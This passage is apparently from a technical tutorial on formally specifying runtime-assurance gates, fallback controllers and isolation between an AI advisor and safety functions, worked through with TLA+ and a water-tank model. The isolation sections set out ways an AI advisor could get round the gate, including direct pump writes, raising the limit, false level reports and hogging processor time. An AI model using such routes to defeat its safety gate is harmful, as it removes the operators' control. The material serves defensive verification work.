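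The deadline should apply to the physical command as well as to the gate's decision. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, describe a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, which they tested on a surveillance drone. In 104 hours of simulated flight, a fallback controller took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash the gate had switched to the fallback controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent this. A property about `mode` alone would have missed the problem, so the tank's specification also needs one about the pump:

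```
[] (turn = "plant" /\ mode = "fallback" => pump = 0)
```

### From English to a formula with FRET

Many engineers would rather write requirements in English. NASA's free Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts a restricted form of English called FRETISH and translates it into temporal logic. Pressburger (2022) explains in *FRET Tutorial* that a requirement can state when it applies (the scope), what triggers it (the condition), which component must act, by when (the timing) and with what result (the response).

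Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of them describes a fallback. The robot has to stop moving when it loses track of the user:

```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

With shorter names, FRET's translation is:

```
(G ((!lost & X lost) -> X stopped)) & (lost -> stopped)
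```

`G` means the same as `[]`, and `X` refers to the next state. The symbols `!`, `&` and `->` are "not", "and" and "implies". The first half requires that whenever tracking goes from working to lost, the robot is stopped in the state where the loss first appears. The second half covers a run that begins with tracking already lost. TLA+ expresses the same thing with primes:

```
/\ lost => stopped
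/\ [][~lost /\ lost' => stopped']_<<lost, stopped>>
```

This formula is weaker than the English suggests, because it applies only at the moment when tracking is lost. It allows a robot to stop for one step and then carry on without tracking, though another requirement might forbid that. If the requirement used "whenever" instead of "upon", the robot would have to stay stopped for as long as tracking was lost.

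Pressburger gives an example of the opposite mistake. An engineer wants an autopilot to hold its altitude while the pilot has altitude hold selected, and writes "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". In FRET, "always" means from then on, so the autopilot would have to hold that altitude even after the pilot turned the function off. The corrected version moves the condition into the response, so that the autopilot shall always satisfy "if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude".

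Leaving out the timing is riskier still, because FRET then defaults to "eventually". *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) mentions this rule in a footnote and gives an example that shows its effect. The example requires an aircraft engine controller to meet its control objectives when sensors are faulty and the controller is following the pilot's commands. It contains no timing word, so on its own it would let the controller take any length of time to meet them.

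One of the dressing robot's requirements was for corrective action "in a timely manner". An expert on the robot put this at 30 seconds, and FRET turned it into `F[0,30]`, which means "at some point within the next 30 discrete time steps". This equals 30 seconds only if each step represents one second. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours with the expert on vague or incomplete requirements.

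FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy all the requirements at once. Pressburger's example is an autopilot that commands a safety manoeuvre when it detects a hazard. One requirement is that it move from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Another is that it move from the same state to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. All of these conditions can hold together, but the autopilot cannot enter both states. Engineers can easily create this kind of conflict when they write a separate fallback requirement for each failure.

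### Taking over from every state

The third property in the table concerns only the fallback controller. `Takeover` describes every state in which the gate could hand over control, with any level from 0 to 9, and `FallbackNext` is the tank's `Next` with a gate that rejects all advice. The model checker starts from each `Takeover` state and looks for an overflow. A fallback controller that pumped at 1, to keep up with normal demand, would pass many tests but still violate the property, because the level would reach 10 if it took over at level 9 and nobody drew water.

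A state can be within the limits and still lie outside the recoverable region. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned controllers in mobile phone networks, calls it a common error to confuse safe states with recoverable ones. In the tank, the two would differ if the pump took an extra cycle to stop. With the pump still at 2 and no demand, a tank at level 8 would overflow whatever the gate decided. (A delay in the sensor has a similar effect, so the gate has to switch earlier.)

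The fallback also needs enough power over the plant. If an uncorrected deviation from normal grows by a factor ρ at each step, the fallback has to remove (ρ − 1)*x* per step to hold the deviation at a limit *x*. For example, if deviations grow by 10 per cent a step and the limit is 50, the fallback has to remove 5 per step. A fallback that can remove only 4 cannot hold the plant at the limit, even though that state still counts as safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* therefore requires the fallback to have more control over the plant than the AI has, since otherwise it could not undo the AI's actions.

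### Returning control

The tank's original gate violates the fourth property because it returns control as soon as its three tests pass. Suppose demand is 1 in every cycle and the advisor always suggests 2. At level 7 the gate accepts the advice and the level rises to 8. At level 8 the gate rejects the advice and the level falls back to 7, so the cycle repeats. The pump starts or stops in every cycle, which would soon wear out a real pump. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*.

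Requiring several good cycles before control returns makes the switching slower. These lines replace the old rule for the pump in the gate's step:

```
/\ good' = IF Cause THEN 0 ELSE IF good < 3 THEN good + 1 ELSE 3
/\ mode' = IF good' = 3 THEN "advice" ELSE "fallback"
/\ pump' = IF mode' = "advice" THEN advice ELSE 0
```

A single cause resets `good` to 0 and starts the fallback at once. Control returns to the advisor in the third consecutive good cycle. With the same demand and advice as before, the fallback controller now lowers the level from 8 to 5 over three cycles, and the advisor raises it back to 8 over the next three. The pump changes every three cycles instead of every cycle. The waiting period must apply only to the return, because the tank would overflow if the gate also waited for three bad cycles before starting the fallback.

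Another remedy is to set a stricter limit for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. The drone in Desai and colleagues' study starts to land when its battery might soon be too low for a safe landing, and the AI regains control only when the charge is above 85 per cent. For steering, the gate returns control only where no possible command could cause a collision within its next two checking periods. Widening the gap between the two limits reduces switching but leaves the slower fallback flying the drone more of the time. On one test route, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, which could cause collisions, 14 seconds with switching and 24 seconds with the fallback alone.

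The sixth property requires normal operation to resume. The obvious formula, `(mode = "fallback") ~> (mode = "advice")`, fails in the model because the advisor may stay silent forever. The version in the table, where `<>[]` means "from some point on, always", applies only if the causes of fallback eventually stop occurring. A gate that counts only cycles with new advice as good violates this property. If the advisor sends a valid rate every second cycle and the level stays low, the advice never becomes stale, but that gate never counts three good cycles in a row. The property also depends on the fairness assumption from the original model.

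Desai and colleagues set a stronger condition, requiring the fallback itself to bring the system to a state from which control can return. The tank's fallback does not meet this condition, because a tank at level 8 may never drain. The tank is still safe, and Desai and colleagues' safety proof does not use the condition.

### Acting without a cause

A small programming mistake can violate the fifth property. In many programming languages the number 0 counts as false, so a gate that tests `if (advice)` treats a suggestion of 0 as missing advice. This mistake cannot make the tank overflow, but under the new return rule the gate ignores the advisor for that cycle and the next two, even though the suggestion of 0 was valid.

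The consequences are worse when the fallback does something drastic. In a nuclear plant, a *spurious actuation* is an action by a control system without a real demand for it, and it can interfere with the plant's other safety systems. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation*, point out that requirements documents usually omit statements as self-evident as "the system shall not actuate spuriously". It is also easier to think of tests for what a system should do than for what it should not. They therefore write properties in pairs:

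```
[] (request => response)      every request gets a response
[] (response => request)      every response has a request
```

This simple reversal works only if the response is immediate. If it may come later, the first property becomes `request ~> response`, and its partner has to refer to the past: whenever there is a response, there has been a request. Pakonen and colleagues use a logic with an operator for "at some time in the past". TLA+ has no such operator, but an engineer can get the same effect with an extra variable that becomes true at the first request and stays true:

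```
[] (response => requested)
```

After one genuine request, this formula allows every later response, even without a new request. Pakonen and colleagues fix this with a longer formula that requires a new request after each completed response before another can start. In TLA+, the extra variable would become false again when a response ended.

In their work for the Finnish nuclear industry, 21 of the 57 design errors they found could cause spurious actuation. One of these was in the logic for a controller that operates a safety device. When an operator switches the controller on, the logic stores the current measurement as the setpoint, the value that the controller then tries to maintain. The measurement comes from four redundant sensors. If too many of them are giving invalid readings, the logic outputs a preset value of 0 and marks it as faulty. Pakonen, in *Examples of I&C design issues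 found with model checking*, gives the property that failed. In TLA+ notation it is:

```
[] ~(measurement = 0 /\ ~fault) => [] ~(setpoint = 0 /\ enabled)
```

The property means that if a valid measurement is never 0, the controller never runs with a setpoint of 0. In the counterexample, the system starts with invalid measurements, so the logic outputs 0. In the next cycle, the measurements become valid and the operator switches the controller on, but the memory block keeps the previous cycle's value of 0. The real measurement is almost certainly higher, so the controller commands the device to close unnecessarily.

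Testers would probably have missed this error, because it requires a restart with failed measurements, which is rare, and then two unrelated events in the same cycle. It came from how two of the logic's 73 blocks handled invalid signals. Pakonen and colleagues do not claim that the error endangered the plant, because they checked the logic in isolation and other safeguards might have made it harmless. A tank gate could have the same fault. If it used a level of 0 until the first sensor reading arrived, it could accept a suggestion of 2 after a restart with the tank full.

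### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose an engineer writes the rule about silence like this:

```
[] (turn = "plant" /\ age > 3 => mode = "fallback")
```

In the model, `age` stops at 3, so `age > 3` is never true. The property therefore holds *vacuously* for every gate, even one that doesn't check the age of advice, and the model checker reports no error.

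Vacuous passes are common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of new hardware designs, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple check, which is to test the claim that the trigger never happens. For the tank, the claim is:

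```
[] ~(turn = "plant" /\ age > 3)
```

If the property that the trigger never occurs holds, the original property is vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the trigger occurs, and the engineer can read it to see whether this is the situation the requirement was meant for.

This check misses properties whose trigger occurs but makes no difference. For example, a gate that rejects all advice satisfies the correct rule about silence, and `age = 3` occurs. To detect this, the engineer can delete the trigger and check `[](turn = "plant" => mode = "fallback")`. If that also holds, the gate always uses the fallback controller, so the rule doesn't test how the gate handles silence. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* describes the general method: replace one part of a formula with "true" or "false" and see whether the formula still holds.

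According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step. TLC users can run the checks above as ordinary properties. Vacuity also affects AI-written specifications. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write TLA+, uses it to separate meaningful passes from trivial ones.

### When switching off is dangerous

All the limits on the tank so far protect against overflow. Suppose the tank also feeds a cooling system, so its level must never fall below 1. If the level is initially 5, the advisor is silent from the start, and demand is 1 in every cycle, the tank is empty after five cycles. The fallback controller is in charge throughout, and all six properties in the table still hold.

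A fallback that handles both hazards has to take the level into account:

```
pump' = IF level <= 4 THEN 2 ELSE 0
```

This rule never raises the level above 6. It also never lets a tank that holds at least 1 unit run dry, because at low levels the pump adds more than demand can remove. The gate also needs a new test that rejects advice at level 1, since a valid suggestion of 0 could empty the tank.

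The drawback is that the new fallback relies on the level sensor. The old one prevented overflow whatever the sensor read, but the new one will cause an overflow if the sensor reads 3 when the tank is full.

Desai and colleagues give each hazard a module with its own gate and fallback. Their drone has separate modules for following its path, planning its route and monitoring its battery. This keeps each proof small, but their theorem for combining the proofs requires that no two modules control the same output. It would not cover two separate fallbacks for the tank, because both would control the pump.

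In many systems, stopping is not a safe fallback. An aircraft engine controller like the one Farrell and colleagues studied has to keep operating when its sensors fail. For self-driving cars, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes fallbacks that stop the car, fallbacks that keep it moving with restrictions until it can pull over, and duplicate systems that maintain full performance. City services also need to keep running. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that traffic lights fall back to a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle, and power grids to rotating cuts that spare clinics and lifts.

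Whether stopping is safe can also depend on when it happens. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that an industrial robot that stops midway through an action can create new risks. He recommends withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points in a test and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. A model checker can try every such point in a model if `Takeover` includes the states where an action is half finished.

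Some designs have several fallbacks and try them in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a robot that has no acceptable action goes through four steps "until one succeeds": it makes a safe stop, then backs up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then searches for new actions, and finally asks a human to take over. The design assumes that a safe stop is always possible, so if stopping counted as success, the robot would never reach the later steps. Success presumably means that the robot has an acceptable action again, and a formal specification would have to make that explicit. Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often robots use each step, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

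A specification of ordered fallbacks has to require that each fallback is safe from every state in which the one before it can hand over, and that the system uses a later fallback only when the earlier ones are unavailable. For the tank, the fallback that depends on the level comes first. If the sensor fails as well, no fixed rule can prevent both accidents, because any steady pumping might overflow the tank and leaving the pump off might empty it. The engineer has to decide which accident is worse. If it is overflow, the last fallback is to switch off the pump and call an operator. If the true level is 5 when the pump is switched off, the tank is sure to stay at 1 or above for only four more cycles, so the operator has to restore the supply within that time.

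## Specifying isolation of the AI from the safety functions

Fallback rules work only if the AI cannot interfere with the parts that carry them out. Engineers often call such an AI "isolated" from the safety functions, but the word covers several requirements, and a system can meet one while violating another.

Aircraft designers faced this problem when they began to run several flight functions on one shared computer instead of giving each its own. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes how a faulty function could then monopolise the computer or the communications system, corrupt the other functions' memory, or send inappropriate commands to their actuators. An AI advisor that shares equipment with the gate could interfere with it in the same ways.

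For the tank, isolation could mean that only the gate changes the pump rate, that advice affects the pump only within fixed limits, that advice has no effect on the overflow protection's decisions, or that the advisor cannot use up the computing time the gate needs.

### Control of the pump

The requirement that only the gate changes the pump rate is a short formula, in which `#` means "is not equal to":

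```
[][pump' # pump => Gate]_vars
```

Every step that changes the pump rate has to be a `Gate` step. This is true of the tank model by construction, because the advisor's and plant's actions leave the pump unchanged. The formula becomes useful when the model includes more of the equipment. Suppose a remote maintenance link lets the advisor write to the pump directly:

```
Remote ==
  /\ turn = "advisor"
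  /\ pump' = 2
  /\ UNCHANGED <<level, advice, age, turn>>
```

If an engineer adds `Remote` to `Next`, the model checker finds a one-step counterexample in which the pump goes from 0 to 2 during the advisor's turn. The overflow property `level <= 9` still holds because the gate acts between the advisor and the plant and overwrites the pump rate before any water flows. Checking this model only for overflow would therefore miss a danger, because a real maintenance link could act outside the advisor's turn. If it set the pump to 2 just after the gate had set it to 0, a full tank would overflow.

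The formula does not protect the information that the gate relies on. An advisor that could raise the gate's limit from 7 to 9 could flood the tank even though the gate made every change to the pump. If the limit is a variable, it needs a formula of its own, where `Engineer` is the action by which an authorised person changes it:

```
[][limit' # limit => Engineer]_vars
```

The stored level reading and the rest of the gate's memory need similar protection.

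### Limits on influence

A limit on the advisor's influence concerns the size of the command, whichever component sent it:

```
[] (turn = "plant" => pump \in 0..(IF level <= 7 THEN 2 ELSE 0))
```

One formula requires that, when the plant is about to act, the pump rate is at most 2, and is 0 if the level is above 7. A gate that accepted all advice would violate this formula but satisfy the one about who controls the pump. The engineer needs both formulas because a maintenance link that set the pump to 1 at a low level would violate only the one about control.

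The tank's fallback controller always chooses 0, so the pump rate also measures how far the advice has moved the system from the fallback's choice. If the fallback is more complicated, the model can calculate its command in every cycle, even while the advisor is in control, and limit the difference:

```
[] (turn = "plant" => pump - fallback \in -1..1)
```

This formula describes the design in which the AI makes small adjustments to a conventional controller's output. It limits each adjustment but not their total effect.

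### Non-interference

The overflow protection should make the same decisions whatever the advisor suggests. To state this, the engineer adds a variable `trip`, which records whether the gate has intervened because of a high level. The gate's step sets it, and the other steps leave it unchanged:

```
/\ trip' = (level > 7)
```

The gate has to examine the advice in order to pass on what is acceptable, but it can decide whether to trip without using the advice. We require that any two runs with the same level readings so far have also had the same trip decisions, however much their advice differed. This is a form of *non-interference*.

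*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea for computer security. It defines one group of users as not interfering with another if the first group's use of certain commands has no effect on what the second group can see. The test is to delete the first group's uses of those commands from any command sequence and run the rest. The second group must get the same output as it would from the full sequence. For the tank, the advisor is the first group and the overflow protection is the second.

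A single run cannot show a violation of non-interference. Suppose the level is 8, the advisor suggests 2 and the gate trips. That run does not show whether the gate would also have tripped if the advisor had suggested 1. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that whether non-interference allows a run depends on which other runs the system has. They call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. Unlike an ordinary property, it is true or false of a whole set of runs. Control of the pump and the limit on influence are both ordinary properties.

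Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty. If they know exactly what the decision should be, they can write it as an invariant:

```
[] (turn = "plant" => trip = (level > 7))
```

This implies non-interference, because the decision is a fixed function of the reading. Comparing two runs is more useful when the safety function is too complicated to restate in one line, for example because it smooths noisy readings or stores earlier ones.

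### Checking two copies side by side

The remedy is to put two copies of the system in one model, so that each run of the model contains a pair of runs of the system. Wayne demonstrates this in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* with a program in which two processes each read a counter, add 1 and write the result back. The counter ends at 1 or 2, depending on the order of the steps. No single run of the program shows that the result varies, but a model with two copies produced a run in which one counter ended at 1 and the other at 2.

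Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, develop the method for a large class of hyperproperties. For Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference, their formula is:

```
P(x1) /\ P(x2) /\ K => [](public(x1) = public(x2))
```

`P` is the system's specification, and `x1` and `x2` are two separate sets of variables, so `P(x1) /\ P(x2)` describes two copies of the system. `K` relates the inputs of the two runs. In the original security setting, it requires the second run to execute only the first run's public commands. `public` is what the observer sees. For the tank, `K` requires the level readings to be the same in both runs, and `public` is `trip`.

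In TLA+, the pair of tanks looks like this:

```
VARIABLES level, turn,
          advice1, age1, pump1, trip1,
          advice2, age2, pump2, trip2

One == INSTANCE Tank WITH advice <- advice1, age <- age1,
                          pump <- pump1, trip <- trip1
Two == INSTANCE Tank WITH advice <- advice2, age <- age2,
                          pump <- pump2, trip <- trip2

PairInit == One!Init /\ Two!Init
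PairNext == One!Next /\ Two!Next
```

`INSTANCE` makes a copy of the tank's specification, and `WITH` gives the copy its own variables. The two copies share `level` and `turn`, which the `WITH` clauses do not mention. Sharing `turn` keeps the copies in step, and sharing `level` gives them the same readings. Each copy has its own advice, so the model checker tries every combination. The requirement is now an ordinary invariant:

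```
[] (trip1 = trip2)
```

The plant's action needs one change, which is to choose the next level freely, with `level' \in 0..9`, instead of calculating it from the pump rate. With the original plant, a copy pumping at 2 and a copy pumping at 0 could never reach the same next level, so the model checker would stop checking that pair of runs and miss any later differences. The free choice also covers sequences of readings that only a faulty sensor would produce.

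The invariant holds for the gate that trips above level 7 but fails for the more permissive gate that tests `level + advice <= 9`. In the second cycle of the counterexample, the reading is 8, and the gate accepts a suggestion of 1 in one copy and trips on a suggestion of 2 in the other. This gate is still safe, but its decision has to depend on the advice. The engineer can instead require that the highest rate the gate would accept does not depend on the advice. Both gates meet this requirement.

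Checking two copies of the tank takes more work than checking one. The variables of a single tank have at most 2,880 combinations of values, and those of the pair have at most 276,480. If the two copies shared no variables, the pair would have more than 8 million.

The copies also have to stay aligned. Because of stuttering steps, two runs with identical decisions may make them at different steps. Lamport and Schneider compare a behaviour to a film of a run, shot at a speed that can vary. Two such films have to be lined up, if necessary by adding frames, before they can be compared frame by frame. The shared `turn` keeps the tank's copies aligned, but systems whose copies take different numbers of steps need an explicit rule. One of Lamport and Schneider's examples is PharOS, a commercial real-time operating system whose designers wanted each program to behave the same however the system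 schedules the programs. An earlier team had proved this for a TLA+ model by recording the system's whole history in an extra variable, which is unnecessary when the proof compares two copies.

### Non-interference in the finished code

A weaker definition of non-interference requires only that advice not change which decisions are possible. Suppose the specification lets the gate either trip or not trip at level 7. Both decisions are possible whatever the advice, so the weaker requirement holds. A programmer could then write a gate that trips at level 7 only when the advisor suggests 2. The specification allows every run of this program, but the advice determines the decision at level 7.

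Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example from security. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original allowed, yet it reveals the secret.

Lamport and Schneider show that a requirement on every combination of runs, such as `trip1 = trip2`, carries over from a model to any system that implements it, while a requirement that some matching run exists may not. The stronger requirement also exposes the vague specification immediately, because one copy can trip at level 7 while the other does not. The engineer then has to decide what the gate should do at that level.

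### Computing time

In the tank model, the gate runs only after the advisor has taken a step, and the fairness assumption ensures that the advisor takes that step. If both run on one computer, the model therefore assumes that the AI will give up the processor. A neural network stuck in a loop would stop the gate from running, and the pump would keep its last rate. A trusted timer therefore has to end the advisor's turn. The branch of `Advisor` that sends nothing can represent a turn that the timer cut short.

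The timer must also leave the gate enough time. Suppose a cycle has 10 ticks of processor time and the gate needs 3 of them. With `tick` counting the time used and `done` recording whether the gate has finished, the requirement is:

```
[] (tick = 10 => done)
```

This holds if the timer stops the advisor after 7 ticks and fails if it allows 8. Ordinary testing could easily miss the error if the advisor usually needs only 4.

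In *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby distinguishes partitioning memory from partitioning time. He says a fixed schedule is simpler to verify than one that assigns time by priority, although it may make the applications harder to design. He uses a system whose functions share no resources as the ideal for comparison.

Giving the advisor its own computer comes close to that ideal, but its computer and the gate's still share the connection that carries the advice. If the advisor sends a thousand messages per cycle and the gate reads each one, the gate may miss its deadline. The tank model cannot show this failure because its variable `advice` holds only the latest message. The code has to work the same way, with a single slot that the advisor overwrites and the gate reads once per cycle. Installed systems sometimes break isolation assumptions like this one.

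### Influence through the plant

Even a perfectly isolated advisor can affect the safety function by changing the water level. In the original tank with demand at 0, if the advisor suggests 2 in every cycle, the level reaches 8 after four cycles and the gate trips in the fifth. If the advisor suggests 0 in every cycle, the tank stays empty and the gate never trips. The advice changes the safety function's decision through the pump, the water and the level sensor, even though every component works correctly.

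The model checker finds the same difference if each copy in the pair has its own water level and the original plant. No design can remove this path without making the advisor useless, since the advisor's purpose is to influence that level. Non-interference is therefore a reasonable requirement only when the readings are equal. Rushby makes the more general point in *Composition of Critical Properties* that in most systems almost every component can affect every other indirectly, so engineers need to focus on the direct interactions.

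Requiring equal readings can hide a serious fault. If the advisor also estimates the level, it can prevent a trip by reporting a level that is too low. Both copies then receive the same false reading and make the same decision, so the check passes. The check is meaningful only if the readings come from outside the advisor.

The advisor can also affect how often the safety function has to act. Suppose the overflow protection fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If high levels occur once a year, the tank will overflow about once in a thousand years, but this rises to about once every three years if the advisor drives the level to 8 every day. Checking the isolation formulas would not reveal this, because the model contains no component failures. One precaution is to count the trips and have the gate stop accepting advice after, say, the third in a month.

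### Government guidance on separation

The December 2025 guide by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies covers many of the same concerns for operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network for the AI to use, without giving the AI persistent access to that network. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers. They also recommend routing new connections, such as remote access, through the organisation's existing approval process and protected entry points. The aim is to keep the AI from being "a persistent attack path into OT".

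A one-way flow suits an AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, because a human can read the prediction and act on it. The tank's advisor, however, has to send advice back in every cycle. The agencies do not forbid this, and they also accept "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary passes on only the data required. In a similar design, the advisor would leave its latest suggestion in a buffer outside the control network, and the gate would fetch it from there. The gate would initiate every connection, so the advisor could not connect to the control network itself.

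The agencies want critical operations to continue undisrupted when an AI system fails. They recommend thresholds at which operators return to non-AI systems, and they want existing safety and incident procedures to cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They warn that adding an AI system to a control network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail.

The agencies write in the guide, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also recommend points where a human can intervene when an AI updates the control logic itself. Operators should log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, according to the agencies.

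Some of these recommendations translate directly into properties of a model.

| Recommendation | Property of a model |
|---|---|
| The AI has no persistent access into the control network. | Only trusted parts change anything inside it: `[][inside' # inside => Trusted]_vars` |
| The system returns to conventional control when the AI performs too poorly. | `[](turn = "plant" /\ score < Min => mode = "fallback")` |
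| Operators can bypass the AI. | `[](turn = "plant" /\ bypass => mode = "fallback")` |
| A human can intervene before the AI changes the control logic. | `[][logic' # logic => approved]_vars` |
| The log identifies the AI's decisions. | Every accepted suggestion has a log entry under the AI's identity. |
| Staff keep the skills to run the plant manually. | None |
| Humans are responsible for functional safety. | None |

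The formulas are stricter than the guide because the engineer has to supply details that the agencies leave open, such as how to measure `score` and what value to give `Min`. The approval formula covers only part of the recommendation it is based on. A model checker can establish that approval always comes before a change, but not that the approver understood the change. Responsibility for safety cannot be one of the properties checked, because it includes choosing those properties.

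The guide is voluntary, and the agencies note that current international standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary information technology, so an operator who wants precise isolation requirements will probably have to write them.

### What a verified kernel proves

If the gate and the advisor run on the same computer, the formulas assume that the advisor's program cannot reach the gate's memory or the pump's controls. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to the hardware, must enforce this. A *separation kernel* is a small kernel designed mainly to keep programs apart. seL4, which has machine-checked proofs of its code, can serve as one.

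The seL4 project has proved that the C code of its verified configurations behaves as its specification requires. For some configurations, a further proof covers the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Security proofs for some configurations show that a program cannot modify data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learn information from them without authorisation (confidentiality).

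Integrity keeps the advisor from writing to the pump or to the gate's memory. Confidentiality also helps, although the tank has no secret data. If no information flows from the advisor to the gate by some route, the advisor cannot influence the gate by that route. However, the advice travels over an authorised channel, and the kernel proofs do not cover what the gate does with it, so the comparison of two copies is still necessary.

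The exact theorem matters too. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues analysed the definitions of non-interference used in a range of verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each one guarantees.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind all of these proofs. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) must be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must leave the kernel in a proper initial state.

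The proofs also assume that devices which access memory directly are either absent or well behaved. The graphics processors that run many neural networks normally access memory directly, so their driver software would need its own verification. The confidentiality proof excludes *timing channels*, through which one program affects another by changing how long operations take, as when an advisor slows the gate by filling a shared cache. None of the project's listed theorems is about deadlines, so the gate's 3 ticks need a separate argument.

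The proofs also depend on how engineers set up the system. If they give the advisor's program write access to the pump, the kernel will correctly let the advisor use it. Some configurations include a verified start-up program that sets the access rights from a written description, which an engineer can read to confirm that only the gate has access to the pump.

The project reports no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified configurations, including the one for multicore processors, and small defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. These are the project's own figures, but they suggest that testing should concentrate on the proofs' assumptions. A computer powerful enough to run a large neural network usually has several cores, so it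 may need one of the unverified configurations. Running the gate on a small separate computer may be easier to justify.

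## Building the model and running the checker

The TLC model checker checks the fallback and isolation formulas against a model of the tank. The engineer gives it a model with finitely many states, the properties to check, and a short configuration file that names both. TLC then runs without further help, so the engineer's main decisions are what to include in the model and what range of values each variable can take.

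### Variables and bounds

The model for this run has six variables:

| Variable | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `level` | 0 to 9 | 10 |
| `pump` | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| `mode` | advice, fallback | 2 |
| `age` | 0, 1, 2, older | 4 |
| `advice` | 0, 1, 2, invalid, none yet | 5 |
| `turn` | advisor, gate, plant | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 3,600, the most states the model can have if the tank never overflows. The model omits `good`, the counter that delays the return of control to the advisor, because including it would raise the maximum to 14,400. Without the counter, the gate sets `mode` to `"advice"` whenever its three tests pass and to `"fallback"` otherwise.

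The value "none yet" is new. The original model started with a stale suggestion of 0, which is harmless as long as the gate tests the age of advice. A gate without that test would accept the 0 even though the advisor never sent it.

The plant's action completes the model:

```
Plant ==
  /\ turn = "plant"
  /\ \E demand \in 0..1 :
       level' = IF level + pump >= demand
                THEN level + pump - demand
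                ELSE 0
  /\ turn' = "advisor"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<advice, age, pump, mode>>
```

Here `\E demand \in 0..1` means "for some demand of 0 or 1", so TLC tries both.

The model caps the age of advice at 3, but `Plant` must be able to produce a level of 10. If `Plant` capped the level at 9, as a real tank does because extra water spills over the rim, `level <= 9` would hold even for a gate that accepted all advice.

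Physical quantities also need rounding. Huang, Topcu and colleagues set out rules for this in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions* and apply them to a drone whose condition a remote computer model tracks. They replace measurements with whole numbers, advance time in fixed steps, and choose ranges to suit the property. If a property depends only on whether a value is normal, low or zero, one example of each may be more informative than a longer range. The rounding has to err on the safe side. If a tank level of 7.4 is rounded down to 7, the gate accepts a suggestion of 2, and the real level can reach 9.4.

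### The search

The configuration file for the tank is three lines long:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
INVARIANT NoOverflow
INVARIANT StaleMeansFallback
```

The two names refer to definitions in the model:

```
NoOverflow         == level <= 9
StaleMeansFallback == turn = "plant" /\ age = 3 => mode = "fallback"
```

TLC explores the nearest states first, an order called *breadth-first*. The tank's starting state has five successors, because the advisor can send one of three rates, send something invalid or stay silent. The gate is deterministic, so its step leads from these to five more states. The plant's step then gives two results for each of those, ten in all, but some of them are the same state. One is the starting state, which the tank returns to if the advisor was silent, and only six are new.

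The search ends when TLC finds no new states. For the tank, the last new states are 27 steps, or nine cycles, from the start. TLC generates 1,480 states, of which 629 are distinct. The other 2,971 of the 3,600 combinations of variable values, such as a pump running at 2 in fallback mode, cannot occur.

If no state violates an invariant, TLC reports that it found no error and prints these counts. Engineers should read them, because a faulty model can easily pass. If a typo kept the advisor from sending anything, the model would have only three states and TLC would still report success. TLC also prints an estimate of the chance that it missed a state, because it identifies each state by a 64-bit fingerprint and two states could in principle share one.

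Liveness properties take more work to check. In a finite model, a behaviour that goes on for ever must eventually revisit a state, so TLC looks for loops in which the required event never happens. If it finds one, the counterexample is a path that leads into that loop.

### Two planted faults

A pass is more convincing if the same check fails on a model with a known fault. One such fault in the tank model is a gate limit of 8 instead of 7, which lets repeated suggestions of 2 overflow the tank in five cycles. TLC prints this counterexample as 16 states, the starting state plus three for each cycle.

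A trace like this is easiest to read backwards. Just before the overflow, the level is 8, the pump is at 2 and the plant is about to act. The error is one state earlier, where the gate accepted a suggestion of 2 with the level at 8. Because the search is breadth-first, no shorter run overflows the tank, though others are equally short. In one of them, the advisor sends its 2 only in the first and fourth cycles, and the gate reuses it in between.

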